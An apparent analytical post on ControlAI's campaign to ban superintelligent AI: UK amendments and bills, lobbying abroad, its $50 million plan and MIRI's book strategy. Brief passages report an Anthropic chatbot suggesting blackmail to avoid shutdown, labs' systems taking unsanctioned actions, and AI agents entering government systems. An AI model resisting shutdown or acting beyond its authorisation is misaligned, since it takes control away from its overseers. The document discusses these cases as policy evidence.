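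Hunt and his allies answered the pessimists by citing precedents. Countries had agreed to cut nuclear arsenals during the Cold War, and over 98% of the world's nations had ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. But nobody expected chemical weapons to cure diseases or make their owners rich, so countries lost less by giving them up. Baroness Harding had offered a closer parallel in the first debate. In the early 1980s, Mary Warnock's committee proposed a 14-day limit on embryo research, when scientists could keep embryos alive for only a couple of days. The rule has lasted 40 years and shows that a country can set a limit before the technology to exceed it exists, though British embryologists had no reason to fear that a rival who ignored the rule would dominate the world.

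Hunt also wanted the government to take Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, at his word. A week earlier, Hassabis had said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in, which doesn't require him to do anything until they agree.

Baroness Lloyd, the minister, did not say whether the government would propose a moratorium. She repeated the policy of regulating AI at the point of use and declined to "speculate on any further legislation". She described a network of ten countries, coordinated by AISI, that develops ways of testing AI. She ended by arguing that Britain would be safest if it became a leading developer and user of AI. ControlAI believes nearly the opposite, so more briefings on the risks might not have changed her position much.

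Five days later Baroness Berger asked the government when it expected superintelligence and what it would do to the country. Leong replied, according to Parallel Parliament, that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, and that this would significantly affect the economy and national security. The reply put the government in an awkward position because it planned no law on the subject, and ControlAI's supporters in the Commons tried to exploit that.

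### The kill switch amendment

In March, Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, took up an idea much like Goldsmith's. He worked with ControlAI on New Clause 12 (NC12), an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill, already before Parliament, was meant to protect essential services such as energy and health from cyber-attacks. Eleven MPs co-sponsored the amendment, seven Labour, two Conservative, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent.

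*"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) would allow regulations giving a minister the power to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system it runs, in an emergency. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that this had created a catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" covers large-scale disruption of essential services, significant damage to national security, and severe, large-scale harm to human life.

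NC12 has safeguards against misuse. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of an order and try to arrange a debate in each House. If ministers closed premises or turned off systems themselves, the operator could go to the High Court, which could cancel the requirements or award compensation. Data centre operators would have to install the equipment needed to obey an order, hold regular emergency exercises, and complete a review before restarting.

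The shutdown power has a gap in the cases ControlAI fears most. An emergency must involve an AI system that a data centre has "used or deployed", which NC12 defines as making it available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services. If a model broke out during training, before the company had released it to anyone, and attacked the power grid, that would not be an emergency on a strict reading. A court might read the words more generously, but a minister with a few hours to act would not want to depend on that.

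NC12 doesn't define superintelligence, although ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* announced that it "defines superintelligence" and could be the first law to do so. The amendment mentions the term once, near the end, in a list of topics that ministers would have to cover in a report every six months. One item on the list is the development of AI that can compromise national security on its own, escape human oversight and upend international stability, "including systems described as 'superintelligent AI'". Superintelligent AI is only an example there, and the shutdown powers don't depend on the term.

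MPs debated the bill on 16 June. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists NC12 in a large group of amendments that the House debated together. MPs vote only on the few amendments in such a group that a member presses. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists three votes that day, on a digital sovereignty strategy, a register of hostile foreign powers, and sharing data with countries that lack fair trials. The government won all three by large margins. NC12 never came to a vote, and the bill went to the Lords without it.

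Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* that by early September peers were asking for similar emergency powers. The government refused, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the same model remained available or companies developed it elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report. That is true of models running abroad, but it is a poor reason for having no way to switch off a model running in Britain.

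### What ControlAI's bill would ban

Sobel then introduced a bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which allows a backbench MP a short speech in favour of a new law. ControlAI had drafted the bill with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, and ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents it as a first step toward an international agreement. Sobel told the House that no company, government or individual knew how to keep superintelligent AI under human control, and called it "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". He also urged MPs to "take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union. *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes both phrases.

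The bill's title is the Artificial Superintelligence Bill in Parliament, but the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* in ControlAI's draft and several news reports. An MP can introduce a bill under this rule with little more than a title and supply the text later, so the version in Parliament could differ in detail from ControlAI's 42-section draft, although the definition that Pinsent Masons quotes is practically the same.

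That definition counts an AI system as superintelligence if it "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert or render ineffective certain authorities (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police) in their work. It does not mention intelligence, and a prosecutor would not have to show that the system was cleverer than anybody or that its developer had used a certain amount of computing power.

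A hypothetical company in Leeds builds a system that breaks into computer networks and can do nothing else. Banks use it to find their weak spots before criminals do, but in the wrong hands it could disable police and army communications for a week. The system adapts its behaviour in ways its makers did not fully specify, so it meets the broad definition of AI in ControlAI's draft. It can also seriously damage national security by making the police and the army ineffective. The draft therefore counts it as a superintelligence, even though most people would call it a very good hacking tool.

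Suppose the police and the army then repair their networks, and the system can no longer get in. Under the definition, it would stop being a superintelligence even though its code had not changed. Whether a product is legal would depend partly on how well the police secure their computers, which the company cannot know. The definition would probably cover any real superintelligence, because a system that outperformed everyone at nearly everything could surely outmanoeuvre the police. The problem is that it would also cover systems that are not superintelligent. The US bill compares systems with human abilities, so it would probably not cover the Leeds system.

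The company would be breaking the law long before its system could threaten the army. The draft would make it a crime to develop a superintelligence on purpose or to help do so, and helping would include any activity designed to materially improve a "precursor skill". The four precursor skills are the abilities to hack into networks, manipulate people into harmful acts, acquire money and other resources, and develop dangerous technology such as biological weapons, all without meaningful human direction. The Leeds company's business is improving the first skill, and the draft would not let it cite the benefits for banks as a defence.

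The British government would run into the same difficulty. *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament by the AI minister (Narayan, 2026), reports that government experts have used frontier AI to find and fix 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 departments. Finding a vulnerability takes much the same skill as exploiting it. A British developer trying to make a model better at the government's defensive work would risk prosecution if the model also became better at attack. ControlAI could reply that this is the purpose of the bill, since hacking is one of the ways an uncontrolled system would get free. That may be a good reason to restrict such models, but it means the bill would restrict much of frontier AI as well as ban superintelligence.

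Someone who recklessly ran a substantial risk of developing superintelligence would commit the same offence as someone who developed it deliberately. A court would have to presume a substantial risk if the person's work had materially improved a precursor skill. New general-purpose models usually improve on the old ones at precursor skills such as hacking and persuasion, so a case against their developers would usually start with the substantial risk presumed, which is half of what recklessness requires. Deploying or operating a superintelligence would be a further offence.

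The draft would also outlaw attempts to automate AI research. A company would break the law if it set out to have AI systems choose research goals or design experiments on AI without a person approving each important stage in advance. This clause is clearer than the main ban, because investigators could check who approved each stage.

### Powers, penalties and duties abroad

The home secretary would enforce the law. Companies supplying large amounts of AI computing power would have to record who was buying it and for what, and report customers they suspected of breaking the law. Developers would have to follow set precautions, such as filtering hacking material out of training data. Inspectors could enter business premises and test a company's AI without letting the company watch.

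The draft brings back the kill switch in a form that could be used earlier. Once a precursor skill was approaching a level that threatened national security, the home secretary could order a company to stop an activity or turn off its systems for up to six months, and could renew the order. This would apply even if the company had broken no rule and no attack had occurred. The power would cover models still in training, which would close the gap in NC12.

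| What a person or company does | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Develops superintelligence deliberately or recklessly, or deploys or operates it | Life in prison for an individual; for a company, £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| Sets out to automate AI research | The same |
| Fails to take the set precautions | A fine that the home secretary sets by regulation |
| Hides information, obstructs an inspector or defies an emergency order | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |
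| Supplies computing power without keeping the required records | A civil penalty proportionate to the failure |

The largest fines match those that Ofcom, the communications regulator, can already impose under the Online Safety Act, but life imprisonment would be new to technology companies. It could apply to people other than the chief executive, since anyone who took part in the work would count as having committed the offence. To avoid conviction, an engineer would have to prove that they did not intend to take part, had no reasonable way of knowing that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Courts would have to consider seniority when sentencing, and the draft includes a promise to protect whistleblowers and people who report their own accidents.

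The bill contains small drafting errors. For example, the section that sets the fine for ignoring the precautions cites the wrong subsection, which covers how often the home secretary must review a document. MPs could correct this within minutes in committee.

The ban would apply if a substantial part of the technical or organisational steps took place in the UK, even if the computers were abroad. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, could therefore break the law by planning a training run there and carrying it out in America. A company that did all its work in California would be free to continue. Google could respond by moving people out of London, which would cost Britain jobs without making the world safer.

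ControlAI answers this in the part of the draft about diplomacy, which would require the home secretary to seek a treaty banning superintelligence everywhere, with inspections and ways of inducing other countries to join. The government would hold a ministerial meeting on the subject at least twice a year and work with its partners in Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It would also write emergency plans and rehearse them every six months. The law could not make any other country sign the treaty, and the ban at home would start three months after the bill became law, whether or not other countries followed. The draft sets no conditions for lifting the ban, so it would last until Parliament repealed it.

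### The letter to Andy Burnham

The government had decided its position before Sobel spoke. On 8 September, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would not support the bill but was "exploring" narrower action on risks to national security. The letter from more than 70 MPs and peers, dated 11 September, appealed to the prime minister over that decision.

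Besides asking Burnham to back the bill, the signatories wanted him to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue an international agreement, and proposed "a coalition of the willing". Stan lists Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and SNP politicians among the signatories, as well as Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The government answered that the bill was not the right approach.

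Sobel had written in July, on the website PoliticsHome, of a coalition of over 125 parliamentarians. When ControlAI asked for a ban, the letter drew over 50 fewer signatures than that, but only 93 of the 125 sat at Westminster, where the letter came from, so the gap to explain is about 20. Some of the members who didn't sign may think a ban goes too far. Others may have missed the email, or may hold a government or front-bench job that stops them from signing. The totals aren't enough to tell which of these reasons applied. Newcomers such as Floella Benjamin also signed, so the number of Westminster coalition members who didn't sign is probably higher than 20.

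Both lists of names are public, so anyone could compare them to see how many supporters went from asking for regulation to asking for a ban. The comparison would be little help in predicting a vote in the Commons, where Labour MPs would have to defy their own government.

### What happened to the bill

Private members' bills very rarely become law. Pinsent Masons blames the shortage of parliamentary time and the lack of government support. The Commons normally sets aside thirteen Fridays a session for these bills, and bills from MPs who won a place in a ballot take priority over Ten Minute Rule bills. When time runs out each Friday, a clerk reads out the titles of the remaining bills. A single shout of "object" is enough to block any of them, so government whips can stop bills that ministers dislike.

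Backbenchers introduce such bills anyway because they draw attention. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) gives this as the usual purpose, and Brown (2023), in *Private Members' Bill on Artificial Intelligence Introduced in House of Lords*, made a similar point about Lord Holmes's 2023 AI bill. A bill can also force ministers to take a position. Sobel wrote that his would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep". It did so to a small extent, since within a day the government had to say publicly that it opposed a ban. Ministers sometimes later adopt a backbencher's idea. The Big Ask, the campaign behind the Climate Change Act, began with a bill that backbenchers presented in 2005.

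Sobel's bill was due for its second reading, the first full debate on a bill, on Friday 13 November, but MPs almost certainly never reached it. It was a Ten Minute Rule bill that the government opposed, and less than a week later the press described a different debate as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI.

The other debate was Ben Lake's. Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who had co-sponsored NC12, had planned to use a Commons debate on the evening of 26 October to call for binding rules on the most powerful systems, restrictions on superintelligent AI and an international agreement, according to Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*. But Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, describes the debate Lake was to open on 19 November as the first. Either the October debate did not take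 place, or Lake did not count it because it was too short or was held outside the main chamber.

By November Lake had more evidence to cite. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all disclosed cases of their own systems taking unsanctioned actions, and AI agents had got into government systems in Australia and the United States. Lake wanted Burnham to use the G20 presidency to lead on regulating what Lake called runaway machine intelligence. Burnham had already described Britain as "uniquely positioned" to broker international cooperation on AI. He had not promised to seek a ban, and MPs cannot compel him to do so through a backbench debate.

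### The government's alternative

The narrower action came on 12 October, when Narayan told Parliament that AI agents were increasingly able to act on their own and that the country had to prepare for serious incidents in which they went beyond their instructions. He announced work on how the government should respond when agents cause serious harm. He was also considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with "loss of control risks", including ways to report near misses. He did not use the words "superintelligence" or "extinction".

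A week later the government tabled an amendment to the same bill that Sobel had tried to change in the spring. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the new clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Both may be right, because the government left the details to later regulations and an industry consultation. If Smith is right, ministers were seeking an inspection power like the one in ControlAI's draft while rejecting the ban that power was meant to enforce.

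ControlAI can take some credit for this, but it is hard to say how much. Its supporters had spent nine months telling ministers that AI might escape control, and had chosen the cyber bill as the way to address that risk. But a run of alarming incidents at the AI companies would have worried any government, and AISI insiders were giving ministers their own evidence. Narayan's statement focused on AISI's testing, including its work on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and did not mention the bill or the letter.

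Narayan also promised that the government would explore how British hardware expertise could help outsiders verify AI companies' claims about their systems. This could matter to ControlAI later, because a treaty banning superintelligence would need similar verification. No country would stop building it without a way to check that the others had stopped.

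## ControlAI's expansion abroad and its 50 million dollar plan

Only a treaty, not Sobel's bill, could bind a company in California. Other governments would have to want one, so ControlAI began briefing lawmakers abroad well before the bill existed. According to Andrea Miotti's impact report, ControlAI's staff had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026. ControlAI later put the total above 300, in the UK, the United States, Canada and Germany.

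### Canada

Samuel Buteau did nearly all of ControlAI's briefing in Canada. lgonza writes that he met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, while ControlAI puts the number at more than 120 in just over nine. Canada has 343 MPs and up to 105 senators, so on the higher figure he spoke to more than a quarter of Parliament. In February 2026 alone he briefed 34 lawmakers. Miotti and colleagues write that he held more meetings that month than any corporate lobbyist or other advocate, but ControlAI, in its own account of its Canadian work, claims only that he held more than any other nonprofit. Lobbyists in Canada have to report many of their meetings to a public registry, so anyone could check the stronger claim.

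Miotti and colleagues call Canada the best proof that their method does not need exceptional people, because Buteau had no previous experience in policy. But he had been an AI researcher for over ten years and had worked directly with Yoshua Bengio at Mila, the Quebec AI institute. Unlike García Martínez in London, he could warn of extinction with some authority of his own. A recent graduate with the same slides might do much worse in Ottawa.

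Four Canadian parliamentary committees took evidence from ControlAI, two in the House of Commons (ethics and industry) and two in the Senate (human rights, and transport and communications). At the ethics committee, Connor Leahy asked Canada to prevent the development of superintelligence on its soil. He also wanted an agreement to restrict and monitor precursors such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems (House of Commons of Canada transcript). On 15 April 2026, he spoke by video link to the transport and communications committee, alongside Emily Laidlaw, a professor of cybersecurity law (Senate of Canada, 2026).

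Miotti's impact report says that ControlAI's work led to these hearings. Committees choose their own subjects, and the government was about to publish a national AI strategy, so some hearings on AI would probably have happened anyway. The campaign's influence is easier to see in the choice of witnesses. Miotti and colleagues list eight experts who testified, six of whom worked for ControlAI, MIRI or the Future of Life Institute.

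The Canadian campaign statement, published in June 2026, defines superintelligent AI in almost the same words as Sobel's kill switch amendment. It asks Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. Its signatories have therefore endorsed ControlAI's goal of a ban rather than just regulation.

The statement is less careful about its evidence. It says that Nobel laureates, scientists and AI chief executives have warned that AI "poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". The text the chief executives signed in 2023 said that reducing the risk should be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They could agree with that without thinking the risks were equally large.

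AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI* counts more than 30 supporters and dates the launch to a few days before the national AI strategy. ControlAI named only 13 people that month. One of them, Martin Champoux, signed for all the MPs of the Bloc Québécois, a Quebec independence party that won 22 seats in 2025, so his signature accounts for about two-thirds of the supporters. A whole party's backing matters more than one MP's in some ways, but it does not show that Buteau had persuaded each of its members. The Bloc also can't form a government, because it runs candidates only in Quebec.

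The other twelve include four Conservative MPs, four senators, and three Liberals who are all former cabinet ministers. That is few Liberals, given that their party is in power and would have to do the negotiating. ControlAI got thirteen personal signatures from more than 120 briefings, about one in nine, compared with one in two for the milder British text. The true gap is probably smaller, because the Canadian list was new and the British one had been growing for over a year. But asking for a ban outright still seems to lose ControlAI some signatures.

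### Germany

ControlAI also has one staff member in Germany. According to Miotti's impact report, the total number of lawmakers briefed in Canada and Germany rose from about 50 to over 100 in the first months of 2026. Canada probably accounted for most of them.

In its German statement, ControlAI calls for the same international prohibition. In April 2026 it named one supporter, Matthias David Mieves. The text still read "Canada should negotiate", and the page invited members of the House of Lords to sign. These errors are easy to fix, and a lawmaker might never notice them. But Miotti and colleagues believe they can copy a success from one country to the next quite cheaply, and the errors suggest that one person covering a whole country has little time to adapt the material.

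Germans had begun to discuss the subject by the autumn. *KI-Update Deep-Dive* (2026), from the technology news site heise online, looked at why ControlAI wants a ban. Hausding's *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026) reported that the Bundestag had scheduled a half-hour first debate for 13 November on a Green motion to limit the risks of powerful AI systems. The Greens could easily have written this motion without ControlAI, and limiting risks is closer to what the British statement asks for than to a ban.

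### Washington

By spring 2026 ControlAI's staff had met 18 members of Congress in person and briefed more than 90 congressional offices. Miotti and colleagues say in their fundraising appeal that this took about one person five months. lgonza says it took the equivalent of 1.2 people about nine months. If lgonza is right, each person reached fewer than half as many offices a month as the appeal implies.

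Congress has 535 voting members, so ControlAI had reached roughly one office in six but met only about 3% of the members. In the UK, García Martínez mostly briefed parliamentarians directly. American lawmakers have far more staff, who take most meetings for them, as Orpheus found in 2023. A staffer can pass on a warning but can't sign a statement on the member's behalf, and Miotti and colleagues report briefings in Washington but no signatures.

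ControlAI wants members of Congress to call publicly for an international ban and then hold hearings on it. Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill to ban superintelligence on 23 September 2026, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). The same day, Time published *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), an opinion article in which ControlAI's founder urged governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". The shared date is not evidence that ControlAI's briefings produced the bill.

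### What the money would buy

In April 2026 Miotti and colleagues asked donors for about $50 million a year, though they say the figure could be anywhere from $30 million to $80 million. That is close to what the Future of Life Institute spent in 2025 and about seven times what MIRI spent.

ControlAI reasons backwards from the treaty. Diplomats and security officials negotiate treaties, and they will take on one that requires this much sacrifice only if they feel pressure from many directions, including legislators, newspapers, opinion polls and their own families. So awareness of the danger has to spread throughout society. People also have to worry about extinction specifically, because a government that faces only a vague dislike of AI will settle for half-measures. Once a few powerful countries want a ban badly enough, they can form a coalition and use rewards and penalties to bring in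 the rest.

About 18 advocates would focus on Congress, enough in principle to meet every member within three to six months. Six more would brief state legislators. ControlAI would more than triple its British operation and build a team as large as its current British one in every other G7 country and at the EU. For another $5 million it could keep at least one advocate in most of the G20. The budget also covers organisers for local groups, policy researchers, and a team to approach journalists, academics and religious leaders in the English-speaking world.

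ControlAI would spend $16 million on advertising. Miotti and colleagues expect this to buy around two billion ad views in the United States, ten times what they have had so far, or only about 700 million at the highest prices they consider. They think people must see a message at least seven to ten times to remember it. Two billion views would average fewer than eight for each of the roughly 260 million American adults, and ControlAI has several messages. It would therefore probably have to concentrate on a minority, for example by showing the ads about 30 times each to a tenth of adults. This fits badly with a plan that depends on awareness throughout society. With $500 million a year, they think they could reach every American at least a dozen times.

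### The 10% estimate

Miotti and colleagues estimate their chance of winning an international ban at about 10% with $50 million a year and about 30% with $500 million, probabilities they say are "produced mostly by gut feeling". By these estimates, the first $50 million adds ten percentage points and the next $450 million adds twenty, so each of the later points costs four and a half times as much.

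They name six barriers. ControlAI has to keep a good internal culture while growing very fast. Its estimates, such as ad views per dollar, have to hold. It has to show that the approach works at this scale and keep raising money if the job takes more than a year. Extinction from AI has to become one of the ten most prominent political issues in the United States and two or three other major countries. The governments that take up the ban have to understand the danger well enough not to pass something ineffective. The United States and China have to join, or the countries that do have to be strong enough to deter everyone else.

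If the campaign has to pass all six barriers, its overall chance of success is the product of its chances at each one, given that it has passed the earlier ones. A 10% overall chance requires an average of about 68% per barrier, and an average of 50% would give only 1.6%. 68% looks high for the fourth barrier and even higher for the sixth, since even decades of climate campaigning have not produced a treaty that binds both America and China to painful cuts.

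The table shows how a lower estimate would affect the case for giving. It assumes that ControlAI needs three years and $150 million, that superintelligence would otherwise have a 10% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people, and that a ban would remove this danger completely.

| Chance of a ban | Average chance at each of six barriers | Average cost per ban won | Average cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
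| 10% | 68% | $1.5 billion | $1.80 |
| 1% | 46% | $15 billion | $18 |
| 0.1% | 32% | $150 billion | $180 |

Charities that hand out malaria nets spend several thousand dollars for each life they save, so a donor who accepts the other assumptions should prefer ControlAI to malaria nets even if its chance of success is 0.1% rather than 10%. But the same sums make almost any work against extinction look cheap. The estimate matters a great deal when comparing ControlAI with other work on the same danger, which is the more useful comparison. Suppose a research group asked for the same $150 million and had a 0.5% chance of making superintelligence safe. ControlAI would be 20 times as cost-effective as the group if its own chance were 10%, but the group would be five times as cost-effective as ControlAI if that chance were 0.1%.

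The risk that the campaign does harm matters more if its chance of success is low. If there were a 0.5% chance that it caused a disaster as large as the one it aims to prevent, by speeding up the race to build superintelligence, a donor could ignore this when the chance of success was 10%. If the chance of success was 0.1%, the campaign would do more harm than good on average.

### Objections from readers

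Commenters questioned the plan's probabilities. The original title gave a 10% chance of a ban for $50 million a year, and one reader complained that the plan didn't explain why the larger budget should yield 30% instead of 3% or 0.3%. Another asked for evidence of the forecasters' past accuracy, such as accurate predictions in earlier annual reports. Others thought this unfair, arguing that people on the forum often give gut-level probabilities and that forecasting skill has little to do with running a nonprofit.

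One of the three writers replied that two of them had guessed separately and that both had come out near 10% and 30%. Their agreement is weak evidence, since colleagues on the same campaign share the same information and hopes. The writer had also begun to give each barrier a probability, which lowered the writer's guess a little, but stopped because adding more barriers can push any estimate towards zero. That worry is reasonable, but the list has only six barriers, and publishing a probability for each would have let readers dispute them one at a time. Miotti and colleagues did change the title.

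A more serious objection was that warning powerful people about AI could lead them to build it. According to this reader, Elon Musk heard that AI was dangerous and helped to found OpenAI, and the same fear led to Anthropic. The reader argued that politicians want power and that governments are only dimly aware that AI could be a superweapon, so they may race to build it if ControlAI convinces them. The reader wanted a movement of ordinary people that was prepared to overrule its leaders.

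ControlAI's staff replied that Sam Altman, an entrepreneur, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, an AI researcher, had both carried on with what they were already doing, whereas democratic governments spread decisions among many people, which should favour caution. They also argued that superintelligence would not give its builder power, because it would escape and probably kill the builder too, and that nobody had proposed a way to achieve a lasting ban without mass awareness.

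The first part of this reply works against ControlAI. If people who hear about the danger mostly carry on as before, as Baroness Lloyd did in the Lords, defence ministries will keep competing with their rivals. The argument that superintelligence would escape its builder is better, but it helps only with officials who fully believe it. An official who half believes it, and thinks AI is immensely powerful and perhaps controllable, has the strongest reason to want it first. A campaign that briefs each lawmaker for 45 minutes will leave many half convinced.

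Another reader, who admired ControlAI's work, thought that at least 90% of its growth should be in the United States, because American policymakers mostly sneer at European AI law and would not follow a British or Canadian example. ControlAI plans to spend 60% of its advertising money in the United States. Its staff answered that two or three very determined medium-sized countries could start negotiations and let the Americans take over later.

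### Emails and videos

ControlAI also tries to reach voters directly. Its mailing list had 180,000 subscribers in April 2026 and more than 200,000 by May, a quarter of them in the UK and the rest in the United States. About 30,000 people had used its online tool to send lawmakers more than 200,000 messages.

British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails, or 1,000 to 2,000 for each signature that lgonza credits to them, a very low yield compared with a briefing. The emails may have helped more by making offices more willing to accept García Martínez's invitations. ControlAI hopes to have two million supporters within a year of getting its $50 million. About 2% of subscribers now respond when it asks them to act, so each request might then produce 40,000 messages, or about 92 for each district in the House of Representatives. Offices could easily ignore so few, so ControlAI would focus the messages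 on a few states instead.

Online video has brought in much larger audiences. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with another channel drew 1.6 million. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of SciShow, Hank Green's science channel, which drew 1.8 million views. Miotti's impact report counts 14 such collaborations, paid and unpaid, with creators who have over 20 million subscribers combined.

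Paid creators do not necessarily agree with the message. Green told the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us, and that he wanted viewers to hear a variety of opinions. Viewers who trust him may therefore have heard a warning that he does not fully believe.

Other organisations also fund media work. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects since it launched a media programme in 2025, and its application form mentions a budget of $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks on condition that 60% of their output dealt with AI's effects on society. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, told the fellows about his video on an experiment in which Anthropic's chatbot had suggested blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video did poorly until Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title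 with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and it then got 10 million views. The incentive to choose such titles should worry a campaign that prides itself on telling people the truth.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, has blamed what he calls "the Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed the rhetoric of "doomers" after someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. An online account in the suspect's name had discussed Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

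Sacks is right that wealthy donors have funded a network of organisations that warn about AI, and that some of them now pay for videos. He is probably wrong that the videos have turned people against AI. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks extinction last among its worries about AI, below jobs and human relationships. If paid videos about extinction had turned people against AI, extinction should rank higher. The finding is also bad news for Miotti and colleagues, who need extinction to become a leading political issue.

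Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which works on fairness and accountability, complained to the newspaper about the money on both sides. Hickok thinks it has led politicians to either embrace AI safety or push back against it, when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

### What the industry spends

Sacks has started a super PAC, a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections. Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump back other super PACs, which accuse safety campaigners of holding back American progress. One of the plan's writers guessed that the industry was already spending hundreds of millions of dollars on lobbying, and possibly a lot more including marketing. If that is right, ControlAI's $50 million would still be several times less than its opponents spend, and the Future of Life Institute's video budget of about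 $1.2 million a year is far smaller still. In the UK, lgonza found 12 AI organisations that employ outside lobbying firms. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each use three firms, while ControlAI relies on its own staff of about three.

Miotti and colleagues know that they would be outspent. They estimate that American campaigns over abortion cost roughly $400 million in 2024 and those over marijuana about $185 million. They think their own campaign can be cheaper because those campaigns have two sides trying to cancel each other out, while almost nobody wants human extinction.

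A ban would have many opponents, because AI companies would lose their most ambitious products and governments would lose from it too. The companies can argue that the risk is small, that China will go ahead, or that safety rules are enough, and many people who are afraid of dying could accept any of these arguments. Opponents also have the easier task, because they can stop a bill in Congress by defeating it just once, in committee, in either chamber or on the president's desk.

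ControlAI has few small donors to offset this. In the plan, it asks for gifts of $100,000 or more and says it can't yet process smaller ones. A reader suggested recruiting hundreds of thousands of people at $10 to $20 a month, both for the money and for democratic legitimacy. If the 2% of subscribers who respond to ControlAI's emails each gave $15 a month, they would raise about $650,000 a year, a little over 1% of what the plan needs.

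## MIRI's 2025 book campaign

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book of about 60,000 words for general readers. It takes hours to read, whereas ControlAI gets 45 minutes with a lawmaker and a few seconds with anyone who sees its advertisements. MIRI's communications staff spent most of that year promoting the book.

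### Why researchers turned to persuasion

MIRI had changed course several times before. Its founders set out in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute moved to alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that are safe for people. In December 2020 Soares wrote that MIRI's latest research programme, begun in 2017, had "largely failed".

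In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, gave two main reasons for its next change. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of the staff more than they expected, which suggested that researchers had less time left. People outside the field had also taken warnings more seriously than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in Time, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Later that year Bourgon attended a Senate forum that Chuck Schumer opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom.

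Bourgon thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of was even less likely to. The comparison depends on the premise that researchers will not solve alignment in time. One defender of the strategy admitted that without that premise they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention". A critic answered that physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed it was unnecessary, so a field can look stuck until shortly before it succeeds. That is a good reason to keep funding research, and MIRI still funds a little, but a government can't base its plans on a breakthrough that may never come.

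Lisa Thiergart, a senior staff member, added a dissent to the update. Thiergart thought research was MIRI's real strength beyond the short term, and that government scientists, regulators and decision-makers in AI companies needed technical evidence more than the public needed philosophical arguments. The book took nearly the opposite approach to the one Thiergart recommended.

In May 2024 MIRI published a communications strategy whose objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI wanted to reach lawmakers and their staff, the advisers they trust (especially those with national security backgrounds), and the voters they have to please. Several people had told MIRI to be more diplomatic. It refused, arguing that other organisations were already offering a "watered-down version of the message" and that only the full message would motivate such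 drastic measures. MIRI wrote that it wanted to "shatter" the Overton window, the range of ideas that politicians can voice without losing credibility.

The strategy listed a short book and a detailed online reference among the projects MIRI was exploring. It ruled out investing in protests or in making Yudkowsky more famous, since his time and energy were already a bottleneck, although the book did make him more famous.

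MIRI is a 501(c)(3) charity, which limits how much it can lobby. A book suits that restriction because it can call for a worldwide halt without asking anyone to vote for a particular bill. MIRI had only two communications staff at the start of 2024, and at the end of the year it was still keeping quiet about one large project, presumably the book. By then MIRI considered an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments acted together to suspend frontier research.

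### The argument

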